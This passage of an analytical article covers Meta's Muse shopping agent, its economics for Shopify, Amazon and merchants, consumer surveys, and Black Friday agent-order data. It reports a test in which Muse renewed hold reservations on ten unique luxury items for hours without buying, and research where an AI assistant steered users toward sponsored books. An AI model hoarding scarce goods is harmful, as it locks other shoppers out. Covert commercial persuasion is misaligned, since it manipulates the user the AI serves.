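Shopify receives $3.20 whether the customer buys on the merchant's website or in Muse. It gains when Muse brings its merchants an order that would otherwise have gone to Amazon, or leads somebody to complete a purchase they would have abandoned. Shopify has little to lose if merchants' websites become less important, as long as the payment still goes through its checkout. A merchant that has spent years building a recognisable website may have more to lose.

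Amazon's position is harder. If Muse bought the lamp there without clicking on an advertisement, Amazon would get $15 instead of the $25 it might have had. By blocking Muse, Amazon risks losing the $15 to protect the $10 from advertising. That makes sense if most of Muse's users will go to Amazon anyway, which is fairly likely given Amazon's share of American online shopping. It may also make sense if Amazon expects that people who get used to Muse will stop visiting its site. These numbers help explain why advertising became one of the main subjects of its talks with Meta.

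Meta has a similar problem. It earns $25 when the customer arrives through an advertisement and nothing when Muse finds the lamp. If shoppers who used to click on Instagram advertisements start asking Muse instead, Meta could lose revenue unless it charges for the sale. It would lose little if Muse only brought in people who would never have seen the advertisement.

### What Meta's fee would change

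Meta does not appear to have announced a rate or a starting date for its fee. It once charged a standard selling fee of 5% for in-app checkout on Facebook and Instagram, but waived it for long periods during the pandemic. At 5%, Meta would receive $5 for the lamp and the merchant would keep $91.80.

The fee is worth paying if enough of the merchant's Muse orders are extra, meaning that the customer would not otherwise have bought from it. If the lamp and postage cost the merchant $60, an extra order through Muse would earn it $31.80 after the fee. An order that moved from the merchant's website to Muse would leave it $5 worse off. The merchant therefore gains overall if more than about 14% of its Muse orders are extra. If Meta charged 15%, as Amazon does, that threshold would be about 41%.

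Sunny K S also argues that merchants will need to distinguish the sales Muse adds from those they would have made anyway. They can't do this with their current reports, which show where an order came from but not what the customer would have done without Muse. Meta could measure the difference by hiding a store from a random sample of Muse users and comparing how much they and other Muse users bought from it, whether through Muse or elsewhere. It has run similar tests for advertisers for years. A merchant deciding whether a fee is worthwhile should probably ask for such a test before relying on Meta's count of the sales Muse helped with.

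Zuckerberg said that Meta's existing apps bring in "several hundreds of dollars annually" per American user and that he expected Muse to bring in more. To do that through fees alone, Meta would need them to be large or frequent. At a 5% fee, collecting $300 a year from one person would take $6,000 of purchases, or thirty orders at the $200 average that Zuckerberg reported. Eastmoney reports that this average includes travel, so ordinary shopping orders may be smaller.

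The several hundred dollars may include more than Muse's own revenue. In the translation, Zuckerberg adds that the figure covers everything Muse's users bring in across Meta's apps, which would include advertising on Facebook and Instagram.

Shopify merchants enrolled by default are bound by an addendum to Meta's seller agreement, but neither company appears to have explained whether Meta would need their consent again before charging them the 5% fee. For merchants who never chose to join, a new charge would be much more serious than having their products displayed in a new place.

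### Does Muse data stay out of advertising?

Meta promised to keep Muse conversations and data out of its advertising systems. PPC Land asked whether that separation would last, noting that Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026. Somebody who tells Muse "I need a cot by March, under $300" has given Meta the product, the deadline and the budget, which an advertiser would normally have to guess from what the person clicked on.

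Meta has a considerable financial incentive to use the data for advertising. If the data improved its advertising enough to raise revenue by just 1%, that would add about $594 million a quarter. By comparison, a 5% fee would bring in $75 million a quarter if 2.5 million people each placed one $200 order a month through Muse. Both sums rest on invented assumptions, but they illustrate how keeping the promise could later cost Meta much more than it does now.

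There is no public evidence that Meta has broken the promise. In October, Zuckerberg said that users could connect Muse to Meta's other apps to improve the content and advertisements they see. This is compatible with the promise if Meta leaves the connection off by default and explains clearly what it does. A user might reasonably want it, for instance to stop seeing advertisements for a cot they have already bought. But Muse data then stays out of advertising only until the user agrees to connect it, and companies are good at designing screens that get people to agree.

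The promise also leaves out the purchase itself. Merchants commonly report their sales to Meta to measure which advertisements worked, and many send these reports from a server, with the customer's email address or phone number scrambled but still usable for matching the sale to a Meta account. If a merchant reported a Muse order this way, Meta's advertising systems could receive a record of the cot purchase without any data from the Muse conversation. Neither Meta nor Shopify appears to have explained whether it excludes direct checkout orders from such reports. A shopper who then saw advertisements for baby clothes on Instagram would probably conclude that Meta had broken its promise, even if the store had supplied the information.

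Training AI models on people's interactions with Muse could also help Meta sell advertising. Meta trains on these interactions unless users opt out, and Zuckerberg said the company had tested using Muse Wonder, a newer and more capable model than the one Muse launched with, to improve its recommendation and advertising systems. The models could learn general patterns in how people shop, so no system would need to look up what a particular person told Muse. Most users would probably mind this less than an advertisement based on their own messages, though they may not have understood that using Muse involved it.

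Muse Confidential VM, which Zuckerberg said in October was coming soon, would give the promise some technical backing, because Meta couldn't pass on conversations it couldn't read. It wouldn't protect the order after the store receives it, or limit what the store reports to Meta.

### Whose customer is it?

Shopify tells merchants that they keep "full ownership of the customer relationship" when they sell through an AI service. Amazon evidently doubts that a store can keep it. Two days after the block, Bishop (2026) asked in *Amazon's fight with Meta* who owns the relationship when an agent does the buying. For the merchant with the lamp, the answer depends more on the customer's second order than on the first.

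The merchant keeps a good deal after the first order. It is the legal seller, has the buyer's name and address, and handles the complaint if the lamp arrives broken. But Ehsan observes that it loses the visit to its website, the chance to display other products there, and the information about the shopper's behaviour that it would use to advertise to them again. The merchant could have shown the buyer a matching shade on its website, but it doesn't control which products Muse mentions.

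The merchant keeps its customer record after a sale through Muse, but Meta has more say over the next sale. Suppose the buyer wants a second lamp six months later. Someone who bought the first on the merchant's website may have joined its mailing list and may go straight back. Under Shopify's terms, the marketing sign-up box may not carry over to Meta's checkout, so the merchant might be able to send a Muse customer delivery updates but not promotions. That customer will probably ask Muse, which may remember the first purchase and return to the same merchant, or may search again and find a similar lamp for $85.

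This matters least for brands that people ask for by name. If a buyer tells Muse to get another lamp from the same maker, the buyer has already chosen the brand. A merchant whose lamp looks much like many others has more to lose, although its customers were probably less loyal to begin with.

How Muse affects a merchant's relationship with its customers also depends on where the merchant sells now. Amazon gives sellers who ship their own orders a delivery address but forbids them to use it for marketing, and shoppers tend to remember buying from Amazon rather than from the seller. Muse would give a merchant that depends on Amazon more of a relationship with its customers than it has now, but would give less to one with a loyal following on its own website. Shopify's word "full" is hard to defend in the second case.

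Shopify argues that AI services add to merchants' existing traffic rather than replacing it. According to Ehsan, Shopify says visits from traditional search engines are 1.3 times what they were two years ago, while visits and orders from AI services tripled in a year. This is some evidence that merchants' websites haven't lost most of their visitors to AI. But merchants' total sales through Shopify grew by about 30% in the past year, so search visits seem to have grown more slowly than sales. The figures also predate Muse, which can complete an order without sending the buyer to another site.

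Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, predicted that some businesses would hold back at first because they didn't want to lose their direct connection with customers. She thought more would join after agents had proved safe. Safe operation would address only part of their concern, because an agent that never makes a mistake can still send a customer's next order to a competitor.

Li also said that Meta was working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how a shopper's agent deals securely with a business's agent. The protocol could give merchants back some of what they lose. The lamp merchant's agent could ask which room the lamp is for, suggest a matching shade, or offer a returning customer 10% off. But Osmonbekov sees a risk that retailers will hand control of the shopping experience to Meta. Much will depend on whether Muse has to pass a merchant's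 offers on to the shopper, and Meta does not appear to have said publicly whether it will.

### What investors made of it

Shopify's shares were trading near $129.86 on 16 September, down about 19% since the start of the year. Early on 23 September, two days after Lütke's announcement, Holloway reported an 8% rise in the shares. Shopify had been worth about $158 billion the week before, so an 8% rise would have added nearly $13 billion to its value.

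$13 billion is a lot of money for a checkout with no launch date. At its current gross profit of $1.49 per $100 sold, Shopify would need about $850 billion of extra sales to make $13 billion in gross profit, seven times what all its merchants sold in the third quarter. Investors may have been betting on AI shopping in general and seen Muse as an encouraging sign. They may also have thought that Amazon's block would send Muse's users to Shopify stores.

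Either way, the rise in Shopify's share price is weak evidence that the partnership will pay off. Meta had already said on 8 September that Shop Pay was coming to Muse, the financial terms were secret, and some headlines implied that a planned checkout was already working. Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the day's announcement. Comparing Shopify with similar companies over the same two days would give a better estimate, but it would still only measure what investors expected.

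Shopify's shares fell on 3 November, after it published its third-quarter results. According to EconoTimes' *Shopify Shares Fall as GMV and Subscription Gross Profit Miss Forecasts* (2026), merchants' sales were $119.15 billion, less than 1% below the $120.03 billion analysts expected. Muse had barely launched, so this doesn't show that it had disappointed anyone.

The companies' own forecasts are more useful. In the results announcement, Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, spoke of building commerce into "every surface, every agent", but its chief financial officer, Jeff Hoffmeister, expected fourth-quarter revenue to grow by a percentage in the low thirties, as it had in the previous six quarters. If Shopify had expected Muse to bring a surge of Christmas orders, it would presumably have forecast faster growth, though companies often forecast cautiously. According to Eastmoney's summary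 of Meta's October call, the AI business might start to add revenue in 2027, but large-scale earnings would take longer.

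## Will shoppers let an agent buy, and does it choose well?

Meta's planned fee and Amazon's concern for its advertising both depend on people letting software buy for them. Many shoppers already use AI to search, but agents placed well under 1% of online orders over the 2026 Black Friday weekend. It is also unclear how well agents choose. In experiments, moving a product within a list could change which product an AI picked, though nobody appears to have published such an experiment on Muse.

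### Searching with AI and paying through it

Three days after Muse launched, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported on a survey by the fashion publication Vogue Business. Only 31% of respondents would let an AI agent shop for them, even one that knew their taste and past purchases. 24% trusted chatbots' recommendations, and 72% would not share card details.

The law firm Hogan Lovells, which attended a Vogue Business webinar in May 2026, described what was probably the same survey and put its sample at over 250 consumers. If so, the 31% could be off by six points in either direction. Fashion is also an unusual test, because many people enjoy choosing clothes but not routine purchases such as printer ink.

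Surveys about shopping in general show a similar gap between searching and paying. Chain Store Age's *Survey* reports that ChannelEngine, which sells software to online sellers, found this gap among marketplace shoppers. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) gives comparable figures for adults. *Britons wary of AI making shopping decisions for them* (Salivio, 2026) covers a British survey by the advertising group Dentsu. The payments company Adyen got a more favourable answer in Britain, which TheIndustry.fashion reported in January in *Almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop for them* (2026).

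| Survey | People asked | Searching with AI | Paying through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChannelEngine | American and European marketplace shoppers | 58% have researched products with it | 17% feel comfortable |
| Figures from Wahba | Adults | 54% have used it for a shopping task | 23% trust it with transactions |
| Dentsu | 2,003 UK adults | More than a third use AI shopping tools | 65% are uncomfortable |
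| Adyen | UK consumers | 28% of shoppers use AI assistants | Almost half would trust it |

The two British results are hard to reconcile, since 65% of people are uncomfortable with AI making purchases but almost half trust it to shop and pay. Some people may trust it and still feel uneasy. Opinion may also have changed between January and June, but the wording of the questions probably explains more of the difference.

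In an Accenture survey of more than 25,000 consumers in 16 countries, 74% would sooner rely on a personal AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them, but only 9% would already let an agent complete a transaction, according to TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* The wording of such questions can matter a lot, because someone who trusts neither the agent nor the friend can still prefer the agent.

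Muse also has less autonomy than the agents described in some of these surveys. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent buying and paying autonomously. Muse shows the shopper the order and waits for approval. Some of those uncomfortable with autonomous purchases might accept this, so Forrester's result probably understates potential demand for Muse.

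Money from brands could reduce that demand. Russell reports in *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption* that 75% of respondents to a survey by the marketing company Quad said they would trust AI agents less if brands' money influenced recommendations. Meta plans to charge businesses for sales, so it would have to convince shoppers that the fee doesn't affect what Muse picks.

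Bain's *Retailers Have a Secret Weapon in AI-Powered Shopping* (2026) found that American consumers would be more comfortable letting AI buy for them if a familiar retailer were involved. That should help Muse at Walmart, but it probably helps Amazon's own assistant more.

### What agents bought over Black Friday

Le Recul's *Meta Muse* (2026) cites the research firm Sensor Tower's estimate that Muse had been downloaded 3.4 million times by the end of September, which leaves out people who use it only on the web or in WhatsApp. In October, Mark Zuckerberg gave a figure of more than 10 million users, but those he counted as shopping with Muse may include some who only asked it to compare products.

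The best evidence on which agents complete purchases comes from Forter, a company that checks online orders for fraud. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts only orders that an agent placed itself, excluding those from shoppers who clicked a link in a chatbot. In the week of 23 to 29 November, Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%.

Over the holiday peak, agents' orders averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. This is a little surprising, because Quad found that people trusted agents slightly more with everyday purchases (39%) than with larger ones (34%). But over the 90 days to 29 November, 72% of agents' orders were for $200 or less, while travel bookings averaged $509. Early users may also have more money to spend than the average shopper.

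Muse leads a very small market. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same period in 2025. Agents accounted for about $1 in every $2,000 that Stripe processed, or less if Stripe's total grew this year.

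$20 million comes to about 92,000 orders at Forter's average of $218 per order. Zuckerberg's figures suggest that roughly 2.5 million people shop with Muse, so even if it had placed all of those orders, that would be fewer than four for every 100 people. Stripe doesn't see every purchase, since Muse can also use PayPal or a saved card at a store with another payment processor. Still, if most of those people regularly let Muse pay, there should have been more orders than this on the busiest shopping weekend of the year.

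*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agents' share at about one order in 6,150. Stripe's payments and Forter's order sizes give a fairly similar result. If Stripe's $40 billion consisted of $98 orders, agents would have placed about one in 4,450. That share would fall towards Manic's figure if Stripe's total had grown by a third or more. Stripe also handles many payments unrelated to shops, such as software subscriptions, so agents' share of retail orders could be higher.

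Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026) cites Forter data for a much larger share, 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value. These figures conflict if agents' orders are more than twice the usual size, because 0.4% of transactions should then make up about 0.9% of the value. The percentages may come from different groups of merchants or different periods. Either way, agents made less than half a percent of transactions.

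Brian Stempeck, a co-founder of Evertune, which tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing". Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, replied that the technology was three months old and that people who used it "seem to be coming back". If Stripe published how many people buy a second and third time, that would be better evidence than the first holiday total, which includes people trying Muse once out of curiosity.

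AI did much more to help people find products than to help them buy. Before the holiday, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cited a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to retail sites from AI services rose 91% in a year. Those visits were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, compared with 17% more likely the year before.

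Adobe counts people who click a link and then buy on the store's site. They are probably readier to buy partly because they have already compared products with a chatbot, so doubling the visitors an AI service sends to a store might not double the extra sales. But these people did let AI do much of the searching and then made the purchase themselves, much as the surveys would predict.

### Growth without a starting point

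Digital Applied's *Shopify Spring ’26 Edition* (2026) repeats Shopify's June claim that orders from AI searches had grown 15-fold since January 2025. Shopify gave no starting number, so the rise could have taken a merchant from 2 orders a month to 30, or from 2,000 to 30,000.

The Black Friday figures have the same problem. *Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales* (Nichols, 2026) reports that merchants sold more than $18 billion of goods over the long weekend. Orders through AI channels were 6.6 times the previous year's, according to *ShopifyのBFCM世界売上高が前年比24％増の181億ドル AI経由注文は6.6倍に* (Media Innovation, 2026).

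Suppose AI channels brought in one in every 1,000 orders in 2025, and total orders grew 24%, as sales did. AI channels would now bring in about one in 190. If they had started at one in 100, they would now bring in about one in 19. Shopify's 6.6-fold increase fits both cases, but a merchant could reasonably ignore the channel only in the first.

Growth multiples also tend to shrink as a channel gets bigger, so growth can seem to slow even when the channel is adding more orders than before. WebPlanex's *How Shopify Agentic Storefronts Turn AI Chats Into Sales* reports that AI-referred orders in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly 13 times those of a year earlier. A store that went from 10 such orders to 130 would have gained 120. If its orders then rose 6.6-fold, to 858, it would gain another 728.

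*Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) reported a 3.3-fold rise from the previous Black Friday, half the 6.6-fold rise for the whole weekend. The two figures may measure different things, such as sales and orders, or they may cover different days. Ehsan points out that nobody has given a dollar figure for the channel. Even a dollar figure would combine agents' purchases with those that people make themselves after following a link.

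Forter reports that agents' orders over the holiday were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, but it doesn't give the number of orders in either year. It also reports that agents' orders grew 16-fold between the start of September and the end of November. Muse hadn't launched in the first week of that period, and Forter first detected it in the week of 21 September, about two weeks after its launch. Any orders Muse placed before then would have looked like ordinary purchases, so some of the growth may come from better detection.

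Another of Shopify's holiday figures is more useful to merchants. Media Innovation reports that first-time buyers made up about twice as large a share of AI orders as of orders from other channels. A first-time buyer is less likely than a regular customer to have come to the store anyway, but some would have found it through Google, so the figure doesn't show how many sales AI added.

### What happened to checkout in ChatGPT

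OpenAI tried to move payment into the chat a year before Meta. It launched Instant Checkout, built with Stripe, for American users of ChatGPT, which then had 700 million weekly users worldwide (Fortune, 2025). People who find a Shopify merchant's products in ChatGPT now check out on the merchant's online store, according to OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI had a large audience and a head start, but it still sends Shopify's customers elsewhere to pay. This is some evidence against the idea that shoppers want to pay inside a chat. Besides weak demand, the reason could also be practical, since a chat checkout has to handle each store's stock, discounts and delivery options, and shoppers can use it only at stores that have connected to it.

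OpenAI is still pursuing purchases through ChatGPT. In late November, Forter was still recording ChatGPT purchases made through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the standard behind Instant Checkout. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Silicon Santa and the art of outsourcing Christmas shopping* (2026) describes a newer product, ChatGPT Wallet, which lets shoppers authorise orders and was at first available only to Pro subscribers in the US.

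Forter lists Muse and Grok among the agents that buy through stores' ordinary web pages, and ChatGPT and Google among those that use protocols. Muse could therefore attract shoppers without waiting for each store to connect, which probably helped it overtake ChatGPT. The share of agents' orders on Forter's network that went through ordinary web pages rose from 15% in the week Muse launched to 80% in the week of 23 November. Amazon objects to agents ordering this way, and Shopify discourages it.

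Forter may not see orders through Shopify's direct checkout, so these figures could understate Muse's use of protocols. MoveTheNeedle.news wrote on 28 November, four days after Muse reached Britain, that Muse could pay there with details saved in Shop Pay at participating stores. This is the clearest sign so far that the checkout Tobi Lütke announced in September has gone live, but it is one sentence in a feature about Christmas presents, and the writer doesn't describe making a purchase.

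### Two tests of Muse

In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Stephen Radochia (2026), who collects old Palm organisers and Apple laptops, describes asking Muse to search eBay for them twice a day. The first list was poor, with items in bad condition or of the wrong kind. Radochia then asked for new or excellent items with a fixed price, newest listings first. Radochia reports that the lists were good after that and saved about half an hour of searching each evening.

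Muse followed clear instructions well but guessed badly at what a collector would want. Radochia could easily correct the bad guesses because Muse had only made a list. If Muse had proposed a single laptop for approval, the shopper might not have known what else was for sale. Radochia does not describe a purchase and was still unsure about letting AI make one, so the test provides little evidence about Muse's checkout.

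Muse can also serve its user well while disadvantaging other people. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) describes an experiment in which the technology site The Verge tested Muse on The RealReal, a second-hand luxury shop that lets a customer reserve an item for 20 minutes. Muse kept renewing its reservations on ten products for hours without buying any.

Keeping ten items reserved takes about 30 renewals an hour. A person could do that but would soon get bored, so the shop may never have needed a rule against it. Many of its products are one of a kind, and nobody else could buy a handbag while Muse had it reserved. Muse spent no money, so the approval card for purchases would not have helped. Limiting renewals for every customer, human or not, probably would have helped.

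### What changes an AI buyer's choice

A reviewer can't easily tell whether Muse would have picked the same laptop if eBay had listed it fifth, but researchers can test for this kind of effect in controlled experiments. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) used a mock shopping environment called ACES, where an AI model is shown a set of products, such as staplers or fitness watches, and only has to pick one. If the model picks the same stapler more often from the top row than from the bottom row, and nothing else has changed, the stapler's position must have affected the choice.

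A product's position strongly affected whether models chose it, and the favoured position varied widely between models. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the favoured position moved from the bottom row to the top, and products' market shares shifted substantially. A merchant could have lost many of its AI customers because of that update, without changing its price, product or page.

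Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference. Telling it to care about price made it more sensitive to price, but position still affected its choices. Asking Muse for the cheapest suitable shoes would therefore be useful, but might not be enough.

According to the study, the bias also does not come from the way models process web pages, and it will probably persist when agents use standard protocols. Muse might therefore favour whichever pair comes first even when it has accurate prices and stock from Shopify, which argues that agents shop better with its data.

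The wording of product descriptions also affected what agents bought. The researchers gave a seller's AI agent data on competitors' sales and asked it to improve a product description. Some of the rewritten descriptions gained substantial market share, although the product hadn't changed. If a pottery can sell more mugs by rewriting two sentences for AI readers, its competitors will do the same, and shoppers may end up with the mug that is described best even if another would suit them better.

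*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) puts marketing cues on a common scale by measuring how much more a product can cost before the cue stops making up for the higher price. If an agent picks a $40 lamp with no badge as often as a $44 lamp marked "bestseller", the badge is worth $4 to that agent.

The dollar amount depends on the agent's sensitivity to price as well as on the strength of the cue. If a badge adds 2 points to a lamp's score and each extra dollar subtracts half a point, the badge is worth $4. If each dollar subtracts only a tenth of a point, the same badge is worth $20. An agent can therefore seem easily swayed by badges when it is mostly just insensitive to price, so the study warns against ranking models by the dollar amounts alone.

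The study also found that AI shoppers responded to only some cues, in a pattern that only partly matched people's, and that different models shared some of that pattern. The AI shoppers also strongly favoured the first option, so a badly designed test could lead researchers to mistake the effect of position for the effect of a badge.

Other work studies how agents deal with other agents. In 2025, Microsoft released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market for this research. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which agents negotiated for consumers, and notes that performance differed greatly between models and that agents sometimes overspent. A shopper with a weaker agent could pay more than another shopper for the same thing, which would matter for Muse if Meta's plans for agents to deal with merchants' agents succeed.

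### An assistant with something to sell

An agent can also steer the person it is supposed to help. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two preregistered experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. The researchers randomly chose some eBooks to be "sponsored". People picked the sponsored books substantially more often when an AI assistant promoted them in conversation than when a traditional search page displayed them.

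In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), apparently the full account of those experiments, participants chose books from a real catalogue with an assistant's help. The researchers later asked them whether they had noticed any bias in its recommendations, and which books it seemed to favour. These questions are worth asking about Muse too, because shoppers can't correct for a bias they don't notice.

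The experiments found no clear sign that persuasion left people with books they valued less. Participants could keep their book or take $1, and the persuaded group and the search group did not differ significantly in their choices. But the $1 offer is a blunt measure, because someone might keep a book worth $3 to them without knowing that the assistant had steered them away from one worth $8.

Meta has given no sign that it instructs Muse to promote particular products, and Muse carries no advertising. The eBook result shows what could happen if that changed. The approval card would do little to protect a shopper whom Muse had already persuaded.

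Retailers can also steer what Muse buys. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) reports that Walmart decides which of its products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. If Muse also tends to favour the first option, whoever orders the list has considerable power over the sale. A store could sell the top place to a brand, and the shopper would see only a sensible-looking recommendation from Muse.

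Shopify may face the same temptation. Digital Applied reports that Shopify is testing Promoted Placements, a feature that would share revenue with developers who build shopping apps on its catalogue. The feature isn't yet generally available, and there is no sign that Muse uses it.

None of these experiments appears to have tested Muse, and several came out before it launched. Muse may do better than the models tested, because it can remember a shopper's size and past complaints and search again after a bad result. It could also have biases that nobody has looked for. The Gemini result suggests that one model's preference for the top or bottom row may not apply to another.

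Meta could test fairly cheaply whether the order of products affects Muse's choice by giving it the same request several hundred times, with the same products in a random order each time. If one pair of shoes were plainly the best for the price, the test would also show how often Muse picks it. Shuffling every list before Muse sees it, including for real shoppers, would stop stores from buying the position Muse favours, though Muse would still sometimes pick the wrong pair. Meta would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.
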